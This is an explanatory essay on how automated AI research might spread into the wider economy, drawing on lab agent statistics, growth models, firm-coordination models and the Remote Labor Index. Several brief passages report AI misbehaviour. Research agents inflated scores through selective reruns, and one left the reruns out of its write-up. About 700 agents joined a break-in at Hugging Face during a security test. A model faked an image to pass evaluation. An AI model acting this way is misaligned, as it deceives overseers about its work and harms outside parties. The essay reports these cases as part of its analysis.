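# How far automated AI research would spread into the wider economy

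## What is automated AI research, and how could it reach the rest of the economy?

Automated AI research, or AI R&D automation, means AI systems doing the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI, in part or in full. Computers have helped people design better computers for decades, so the loop itself is old. Its present scale is recent. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run agents, programs that use a language model to write and execute code, read the results and carry on for hours without a person typing each next instruction. Such systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

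Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the technology sector. Some economic models predict explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising (some writers use the phrase for growth about ten times today's rate). Others predict gains too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in national statistics. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how a result in an AI laboratory would come to change what people make and buy.

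### What AI researchers do

A large AI model acquires its abilities in training, when a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Researchers look for ways to improve this process, such as a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes. They write code to try an idea, run experiments on a smaller model, compare the scores with those of the old method and argue about whether the difference is real. If the idea works, engineers build it into the next large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) also lists steps such as writing the tests that judge a model and watching a run for bugs or unsafe behaviour. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest of the work.

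AI research uses compute, the computing power for training, testing and running models. A good research idea often improves algorithmic efficiency, so a given level of capability takes less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

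The research group Epoch AI has tried to list all the work involved in AI research and development. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides that work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far AI has taken it over. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of the task while a person directs it closely and combines the pieces. At 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request under supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The scores are the authors' own judgement, but a full list makes it harder to treat a measure of coding automation, which is easy to obtain, as a measure of research automation.

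Whether AI can automate research is a separate question from how much of the work it already does. Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do the work after that point because companies change slowly or regulation requires it. Conversely, a company can give agents an enormous volume of work while still depending on its staff for the parts that determine whether the work was worth doing. At OpenAI in September 2026, people still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI nonetheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction,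 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

### Where automation stood in late 2026

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports success rates for the work its researchers delegate to agents. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

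Part of the rise may not come from better models. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. A researcher who has learned which tasks agents fail at will stop assigning them.

The volume of use is easier to establish. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In mid-August, the company's figure was 3.1 for every human workday. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, which fits the doubling time of about a month that Emberson calculated in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running time only measures activity, though,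 and OpenAI's interviewees complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. Still, in response to a hypothetical survey question, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents.

Epoch AI tested whether an agent can make a discovery of its own, which OpenAI's success rates do not cover. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. It told them to invent a new technique for post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human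 method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training down. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents inflated their scores by rerunning near-identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Two newer models had probably seen the paper in their training data and still could not fully match the human method, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as coming up with one.

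In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by another method. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors grade the output. The agents completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These findings conflict less with OpenAI's than they first appear to, because OpenAI counts successes at tasks that a person has already chosen and described, while the other two tests leave most of the choosing to the agent. One technique and two papers are a tiny sample, however, and newer models have since been released. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key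 insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. "Led" corresponds roughly to a 4 on Epoch's scale, and Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance was probably the main cause, but had no controlled experiment to test this. Scores on defined tasks may also overstate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time were 33 times as long in benchmark-based estimates as in OpenAI's internal data.

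### Three routes outward

Automated AI research would reach hospitals and haulage firms most directly through the products AI laboratories sell. Better research yields models that can do more, or do the same for less money, and OpenAI names cheaper advanced intelligence among its reasons for automating research. The effect on other industries depends largely on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from broad ones, which are useful for work across the economy. A laboratory could become very quick at cutting training costs without its models getting any better at handling insurance claims.

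Automated AI research could also reach the economy through other sciences. AI that found drugs or battery materials faster would expand what the economy can do even if nobody outside research used it. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level in AI R&D at running costs close to today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They also warn that even systems beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval. Scientists have begun using the tools. In OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), Kevin Weil, the vice-president for its science programme, describes fast-growing use but adds that "we're still early".

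The third route is spending, which doesn't require any discovery. Companies that expect AI to be valuable buy chips, power equipment and land for data centres now, which gives work to electricians and turbine makers long before the products pay off. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. How much this spending raises a country's output depends partly on where the equipment comes from, since national accounts subtract imports. Spending can also create a feedback loop, because a richer economy can finance more compute. Whether such loops could produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people or compute, depends on how strong each link is.

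### From a discovery to a boiler repair

A made-up example of a heating-repair firm with ten technicians shows what has to happen for automated AI research to reach the rest of the economy. The technicians make 30 visits a day, but on ten of them they have the wrong part and must come back another time, so the firm completes 20 repairs a day.

Suppose an automated research system discovers a training method that makes models more dependable on long jobs with many small steps. Once a developer trains a model this way, the discovery becomes a capability. The model can take a customer's description and photograph of a broken boiler, work through the manufacturer's manuals and identify the part that has probably failed, without losing track of the task halfway through.

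Before customers can benefit, a software company has to turn the capability into a product, connect it to the customer's calendar and stockroom, set a price, and make someone responsible for mistakes such as ordering the wrong pump. A model that does well on tests can still disappoint at this stage. When Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried leading models on Epoch AI's own office work in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two best scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

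The next step is adoption. The owner and thousands of other owners must hear of the product, trust it and pay for it. Economists call the spread of a technology across firms, people and tasks diffusion. The people nearest to a technology tend to adopt it first. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that use of Codex was nearly universal within OpenAI, and lower and more uneven outside it.

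Buying the product changes little by itself. If the vans still leave each morning with the same standard box of parts, the technicians will make the same wasted trips even when the diagnosis is correct. The owner also has to restock each van according to the day's predictions, teach the clerk to ask callers for photographs, and clean up ten years of careless stock records. These are examples of complementary investment, which is the training, data, reorganisation and equipment a firm needs before a new technology pays off. It takes money and time up front, and for a few weeks the firm may well complete fewer repairs than before.

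Output rises only after this, when the same 30 visits yield 24 repairs instead of 20. Somebody still has to drive to the house and fit the part, and a better model doesn't shorten the drive. Economists call a task like that a weak link. It limits total output because it improves slowly and nobody can skip it.

### How economists would measure the change

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a given period, counting only what each producer adds. The heating firm charges $300 for a repair and buys a $100 part, so it adds $200 per repair, or $4,000 a day on 20 repairs. With 24 repairs a day, it adds $4,800 minus $200 for the software subscription, or $4,600, which is 15% more than before. The subscription also counts toward GDP, through the software company. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which strips out price changes, so a fall in the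 price of repairs does not count as a fall in output.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The firm has the same ten technicians and the same vans, so its whole 15% gain is TFP growth. If a country's output grows by 3%, and extra workers and equipment account for 2 percentage points of that, its TFP growth is 1%.

Capital deepening is an increase in machines, buildings and software per worker. If the owner raises the value of equipment per technician from $50,000 to $60,000, that is a 20% deepening. The technicians may get more done, but TFP does not rise, because the extra equipment explains the extra output.

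How much more they get done depends on the elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more equipment brings 0.3% more repairs, the elasticity is 0.3, and the 20% deepening brings a little under 6% more repairs. In symbols, the elasticity of output Y with respect to input X is d log Y / d log X, the slope of Y plotted against X on logarithmic axes.

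The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose office work (diagnosis, quotes, scheduling) becomes 10% cheaper relative to hands-on work, and the firm responds by using 5% more of it for every hour a technician spends on site. The elasticity of substitution is then about 0.5. The figure matters most when AI makes one kind of work abundant and leaves another scarce. The textbook formula, with equal weights on office work O and hands-on work H, is

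Y = (½·O^ρ + ½·H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ). Start with one unit of each and multiply the office work by a hundred. At an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, and no further quantity of office work will ever take it past double. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase raises output about thirtyfold. Nobody who has waited in for a boiler repair would expect the second result from ten technicians.

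## Would better AI researchers make AI better at other work?

Most models of AI progress treat capability as a single number, so in these models anything that makes AI better at AI research also makes it better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability (C₁), which is used to improve algorithms, from broad capability (C₂), which is used to produce economic output.

### A loop that runs on narrow capability

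Algorithmic efficiency (A) affects the rate at which researchers add to it (Ȧ) in two ways. Directly, past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. Indirectly, greater efficiency raises narrow capability, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of the indirect path is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency brings 0.7% more narrow capability, and 1% more narrow capability speeds up discovery by 1%, the path has a strength of 0.7.

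Write ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X. Efficiency then keeps accelerating, with no growth in people or compute, when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1.

The threshold is one because, above it, a doubling of efficiency more than doubles the rate of improvement, so the percentage growth rate rises. (On a rough calibration, Cunningham's group puts the loop below the threshold for now.)

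Broad capability does not appear in this condition. The paper's diagram places it outside the loop, with an arrow leading to economic output and none leading back. Training could therefore become cheaper at an ever faster rate while the resulting models improved at hospital administration no faster than before. In practice, this probably could not go on indefinitely. This version of the model leaves out training compute, and a company whose products had stopped improving would have trouble raising the money to pay for it.

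### What the superelasticity measures

Growth in broad capability depends on how fast efficiency grows and on the pass-through, ε(C₂, A), which is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If efficiency grows by 10% a year and the pass-through is 0.5, broad capability grows by 5% a year. As long as the pass-through stays at 0.5, if efficiency grows faster, broad capability grows faster in proportion.

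The pass-through may change, however, and the superelasticity measures how. It is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%. Adding it to the earlier condition gives the requirement for a self-sustaining acceleration in broad capability:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1.

The extra term comes from the multiplication in the example above. Broad capability's growth rate equals the pass-through times efficiency's growth rate, so its percentage change is the sum of the percentage changes in those two factors. When efficiency rises by 1%, the percentage change in efficiency's growth rate is the sum of the first two terms minus one, and the percentage change in the pass-through is the third term. Broad capability's growth speeds up if these two changes add up to more than zero.

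Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. By the time efficiency has doubled, its growth has risen from 10% to about 11.5% a year, but the pass-through has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.41. Broad capability now grows by 4.7% a year, down from 5%, even though AI research is accelerating. If the superelasticity stayed at −0.3 permanently, broad capability would never exceed about 5.3 times its starting level, however efficient the algorithms became.

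Nobody has measured this term for AI capability as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, have risen in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. However, this inference assumes that better algorithms affect capability in the same way as more compute, and they cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small. Benchmark scores could also keep rising in a straight line while the improvements carry over less and less to work that benchmarks cover badly.

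Even with a steady pass-through to broad capability, output might not rise to match, because some tasks, such as a technician's drive to a house, would take as long as before. The paper avoids this problem by defining broad capability by its economic value. Otherwise, the formula would need another superelasticity for the step from capability to output.

### Why the two could part, and how they could rejoin

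Some work takes almost no effort to check. A program runs or crashes, a new training method reaches the target score sooner or it doesn't, and software can verify a formal proof line by line. An AI system can try thousands of solutions to such a problem and learn from the ones that pass. Nobody can test thousands of plans for reorganising a hospital ward this way, because the results take months to arrive and the staff may disagree about whether a plan worked.

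Results are easy to check in many fields besides AI research, so the distinction between narrow and broad acceleration is less sharp than the notation implies. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and software, and they picture breakthroughs in computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. Some of those gains would be worth a lot of money.

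Messy work also leaves poor records. Programmers keep every version of their code, but site managers seldom write down why they delayed a concrete delivery. With so little data on messy work, ordinary scaling could make AI better than people at optimising algorithms but not at other work, and the pass-through would fall. Cunningham's group finds this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Other researchers expect AI to take over ordinary jobs before research.

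Automated researchers might close the gap. AI companies already spend heavily on post-training data and practice environments, and AI systems could help design more of these environments, in which a model attempts simulated tasks and receives a score. For instance, an automated laboratory could build a simulated claims department, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as a well-handled claim.

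A larger change would come from models that learn on the job. Today, developers mostly train a model and then release it with its internal numbers fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might happen to find a method that needs few examples and keeps updating the model while people use it. Such a model could learn which pumps fail in which houses from a month of use at the heating firm, without a dataset prepared in advance. This would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. But they doubt that current research agents are good at finding such breakthroughs, and the agents' failure in Epoch AI's experiment somewhat supports that doubt.

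### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind working paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give a different reason why impressive models may leave the economy looking much the same. (Koh also co-wrote the paper on narrow and broad capabilities.) They argue that benchmarks compare one AI with one person, whereas most production takes place in organisations. In their view, the economic effect depends on whether AI can out-produce a firm of people whose skills complement one another.

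The model separates competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). It starts with fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are the best at helping a team work together. A firm's competence is calculated using the formula for the heating firm, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the weaker skill pulls the result down. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would therefore be more competent than any of these people alone, but less competent than that team.

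Higher competence raises a firm's output by the same proportion at any size. Coordination determines how large the firm should be. As a firm grows, its members can specialise, which raises output per worker, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose information in handovers. In the example, output per worker peaks at a size of

m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the members' average coordination. At 0.75, the best size is six people. It is 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99, so a small improvement near the top makes a very large difference. Above 1 there is no best size, and a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

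The paper calls AI "supercompetent" when it exceeds every human at every task, and "supercooperative" when its coordination passes 1. Before AI arrives, specialists earn 4.15 times the cost of running one copy of the AI, and coordinators earn 2.41 times that cost. An AI that matches the average person on both measures lowers those wages to 2.90 and 1.30, because firms can run as many copies as they like and human skill becomes less scarce. All fourteen people keep their jobs. A supercompetent AI with unchanged coordination lowers wages to 0.39 for specialists and 0.48 for coordinators. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because they make teams of AI copies more productive. AI firms still have about seven members.

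If AI becomes supercooperative instead, one giant AI firm supplies all of a very large market. Specialists keep a small niche market, while some coordinators lose their jobs because AI no longer needs them. When AI crosses both thresholds, specialists still have work but coordinators don't. The paper covers only the region just past the thresholds, not what happens if AI keeps improving. Imas concluded on Substack that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment or market structure.

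In this model, jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. In a variant where people can earn 1 by staying out of these firms, raising the AI's task scores from 3 to 3.4 makes one mixed firm gradually replace all its specialists. When coordination rises instead, with task scores fixed at 4, all twelve specialists keep working until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then undercut the human firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs together. This is well below the supercooperative threshold, so a sudden loss of jobs in this model does not require a giant firm.

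Imas and colleagues present this as a set of scenarios, not a forecast, and admit that the formula for firm size is somewhat ad hoc. The giant firm also needs a practically unlimited market, and they expect regulation, capacity limits and competition between AI providers to hinder its growth. The analysis is useful for the direction of each effect and for its warning that average benchmark scores can miss the ability that matters.

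The paper judges that AI agents still coordinate poorly. It cites an estimate by Toby Ord that a team's output rises with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the number of agents would therefore raise output by 39% to 60%, whereas with a supercooperative AI it would more than double output. (The estimate doesn't count the benefit of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using a team.) Agents can also act together when nobody wants them to. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be working through a cybersecurity test. The paper treats this as a coordination failure because a firm gains nothing when agents work together on the wrong goal.

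Automated AI research might improve coordination between agents sooner than other broad abilities. Laboratories that run thousands of agents on their own research have a strong incentive to make them work well together, and they can measure progress by tracking how output changes as they add more copies. Better rules for how agents interact may help even if the models themselves don't improve. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to their contribution, and gradually take on specialised roles. Any such gains would speed up AI research and also help ordinary firms, which would raise the pass-through. It is less clear how much they would help an agent deal with a confused customer.

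### A test on real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly measuring broad capability. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animations, audio work and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

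An AI system receives the brief and files and produces its own version. Trained human evaluators then compare it with the professional's on a three-point scale. A score of 1 means a reasonable client would reject the AI's version, 2 means it meets the brief as well as the professional's, and 3 means it is better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects scoring 2 or 3. The evaluators give one overall judgement because detailed checklists proved unreliable, especially for design, where work could meet every item and still look amateurish. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

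The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. In thirteen months, the best result rose from about six accepted projects to nearly a hundred.

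The percentages make the improvement look more abrupt than it was, because a small gain in quality can make many nearly acceptable projects acceptable at once. Mazeika and colleagues also use an Elo scale, as in chess, which sets the human freelancers at 1,000 points and treats a gap of 400 points as odds of ten to one. By that rule, a system with a 2.5% success rate is about 640 points below the freelancers, one with 15.8% is about 290 below, and one with 41.3% is about 60 below. Scores therefore rose by about 40 points a month until July and 55 a month afterwards. The difference between those rates may be noise, since there were only six successes at the start, but the overall rise is far too large to be noise.

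This is strong evidence that AI is improving at more than code and mathematics. The projects call for visual judgement and for handling many kinds of files, and no program can mark them reliably. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the marking by tuning an AI judge to agree with human evaluators on older models' work, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would see that the actual model was crude. An automated laboratory that trained models against a judge like this would risk teaching them to produce more convincing fakes.

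Progress was also uneven in a way that coding results would not predict. On software tasks, AI tends to fail more often as the work gets longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the index. The agents it tested could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A single number for broad capability, such as C₂, does not show these differences.

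The index provides less evidence about coordination. Each project arrives with a complete brief, and the designers left out work that involves dealing with people, physical labour or waiting to see results, so the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Imas and colleagues observe that AI has disrupted online freelancing more than other work, with fewer jobs and lower earnings, and they attribute this to how little coordination a freelancer needs. Another, simpler explanation is that a client can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anybody. Either way, freelance projects are probably among the easiest places for AI to replace a person. Fable 5.2 was also among the models that fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

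The 41.3% automation rate also doesn't measure the share of freelancers' income that AI could take, because it counts a cheap logo and an expensive animation equally and ignores the cost of the attempts. In July the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and 15.8% of its projects were acceptable. If it had spent the full allowance every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of about $630 for the freelancers. Actual spending was lower by an unknown amount, but a client would also have had to pay someone to identify the acceptable projects.

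It is even harder to tell how much of the rise came from better AI research. The index rose while Claude was taking over a growing share of Anthropic's AI R&D work, but larger training runs could have caused both trends. The agents' working conditions also changed. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts, and it says the criticism improved the results. To measure the contribution of better AI research, a laboratory would have to train two models with the same compute and data, give only one of them the algorithmic improvements that AI had discovered, and have people score both on the same 240 projects.

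## How much of AI's economic value would come from research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that a technology able to fully automate research would be worth more doing everyone else's jobs. They accept that fully automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. Their view conflicts with that of the heads of AI companies, who often describe the benefits of AI in terms of science. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". If Erdil and Barnett are right, automated AI research would change the economy mainly by producing better AI for ordinary work, and much less by speeding up other sciences.

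### Research's share of past growth

Erdil and Barnett begin with how much R&D has added to labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in the United States. For private research, they use the Bureau of Labor Statistics series *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, which estimates that privately financed R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1988 and 2022. For public research, they use *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which estimates that it accounted for about a quarter of TFP growth. TFP grew by about 0.8% a year, so a quarter of it is another 0.2 points.

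That makes 0.4 percentage points a year, or half of TFP growth. Labour productivity grew faster than TFP, at 1.9% a year, mostly because workers had more equipment to work with. Dividing 0.4 by 1.9 gives 21%, which is why Erdil and Barnett say R&D has driven only a fifth of productivity growth. This capital deepening accounts for about half, and they attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge.

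The public part of the sum depends heavily on one careful study. Fieldhouse and Mertens went through the major postwar changes in research budgets at five federal agencies, picked out those unlikely to be reactions to the economy, and tracked productivity afterwards. More money for non-defence research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence of a lasting gain from defence research within 15 years. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they lower their estimate of the public share of TFP growth to a fifth, which barely changes the total.

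### Ordinary work against research

Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, because past growth doesn't show where additional workers would raise output most. In the US economy, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. They estimate that R&D's elasticity is roughly a fifth of that, or 0.12. Even if research were responsible for all TFP growth, an assumption they consider unsupported, they calculate that its elasticity would be about 0.3. If these figures held for very large changes, ten times as much labour would roughly quadruple output. Ten times as much R&D would raise it by about a third at an elasticity of 0.12, and double it at 0.3.

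A literature review by the consultancy Frontier Economics found an even lower average R&D elasticity, 0.07, after correcting for selection bias. However, many of the studies it covers don't count the benefits to other firms.

However, a tenfold increase in research takes far fewer workers than a tenfold increase in all labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the same group of AI workers would be a percentage increase about 20 times larger in research. Even if the elasticity for research is only a fifth as high, the first AI workers would add about four times as much to output in research as in ordinary jobs.

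The advantage of putting AI workers into research shrinks as their numbers grow. Suppose they were as good as people at everything, and either all of them had to do research or all of them had to do ordinary work. At an elasticity of 0.12, research would be the better choice until they amounted to about three-quarters of today's workforce. This estimate is generous to research, because R&D spending also pays for laboratories and equipment and the benefits take years to arrive. Still, it suggests that Erdil and Barnett's comparison works best when AI labour is already plentiful.

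They have a separate reason to expect ordinary work to come first, even before then. A company that automates its invoicing keeps most of the savings, at least for a while, whereas a company that pays for research keeps only part of the benefit, because competitors learn from it and customers get better products. AI developers sell to whoever pays, so more of their systems may do ordinary work such as invoicing than a government interested in long-run growth would choose.

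### What a research job consists of

Erdil and Barnett also dispute the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else later. They argue that people expect this because they picture research as abstract reasoning, which AI is good at. To test that picture, they took a medical scientist's tasks from O\*NET, the US government's survey of what each occupation involves, and judged whether each could be done with language, logic and mathematics alone. The table shortens the task descriptions.

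| Importance | Task | Is abstract reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microbes | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease and treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses, immunisation methods and drug manufacturing | Yes |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments, analyse data, present findings | No |
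| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study human and animal health and physiology | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of disease | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Work with health departments and industry on safety standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and researchers on applications of the sciences | Yes |

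The answer was yes for six of the fourteen tasks, but for only one of the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of twelve research occupations and found a similar pattern. Much of the work needed someone to be physically present, or an agent that could operate complicated software. They reason that by the time AI can do all this, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

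Some of the labels are debatable. Teaching laboratory procedures is oddly marked as needing only abstract reasoning, while planning a study is marked as needing more. At least four of the tasks marked "no" clearly need hands or instruments, but others, such as investigating how a disease spreads, mix desk work with fieldwork. A yes-or-no label also hides the benefit of partial automation. If all fourteen tasks took equal time and AI did the six marked "yes" at no cost, a scientist who spent the whole week on the other eight could get through 75% more work. That would be a large gain for medicine, but far from an explosion.

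The evidence since 2025 partly supports Erdil and Barnett. The agents that were given the questions of two unpublished papers completed all the engineering but made no progress on the questions, so coding and reasoning were not enough to do a research job. However, what they lacked was the judgement to choose a promising direction, which physical or social skills would not have provided.

Their predicted order is harder to defend for AI research. Judging by Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude does and by Epoch AI's trials of office work, the automation of AI research seems to be at least as far along as that of ordinary office work, and well ahead of that of physical work, including lab experiments.

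Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that decades of better software and laboratory equipment had not dramatically accelerated science. That was reasonable evidence in 2025, before agents could carry out long coding tasks. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which suggests that AI research may be different.

### What the growth figures leave out

Contrary to a common reply, the official figures do include the benefits of R&D that spill over to other firms. The 0.2 points from private research are an estimate of those spillovers. The series leaves out the direct return to the firm that paid for the research, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics tells users to count both.

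The national accounts record the direct return elsewhere, as a contribution from capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts it at 0.1 points a year between 1987 and 2024, when labour productivity grew by 2.0% a year. The annual data in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, give 0.13. Adding the direct return to the private spillovers and the revised estimate for public research gives about 0.5 points, which raises R&D's share from a fifth to a quarter.

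This also weakens a check that Erdil and Barnett ran on their accounting. Capital deepening explains about five times as much growth as private R&D, and US firms spend about five times as much on capital ($5 trillion a year) as on R&D ($1 trillion). Erdil and Barnett took this match as a sign that their estimates were right. But it may be a coincidence, because firms set research budgets by what they expect to gain themselves, and the 0.2 points measure what other firms gain.

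A larger uncertainty is that the spillover estimates depend on rates of return that government statisticians assume. In *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) assumed a 30% return for private research and 10% for public. At 10%, public research contributed only 0.05 points a year, about a quarter of what Erdil and Barnett allowed for it, so their figure favoured their opponents. But if the business-sector series uses the same 30% and the true return is 60%, the private contribution doubles and R&D's total share is a little over a third.

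Returns well above 30% are plausible. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated that each dollar spent on innovation brings society between $4 and $20, according to a summary by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank (ITIF, 2020). Even with such high returns per dollar, research could account for only a modest share of growth, because the US spends so much less on research than on wages. But the high returns do strengthen the case for sending early AI workers into research.

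Capital deepening also depends on research, since firms buy new machines partly because research has made them worth buying. With elasticities of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, each point of TFP growth brings about 1.7 points of labour productivity growth once investment catches up. Crediting R&D with this extra investment raises its share from Erdil and Barnett's original fifth to about 35%. But a larger workforce also attracts investment in the same proportion, so labour's fivefold advantage in the elasticities stays the same.

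### Crediting ideas with nearly everything

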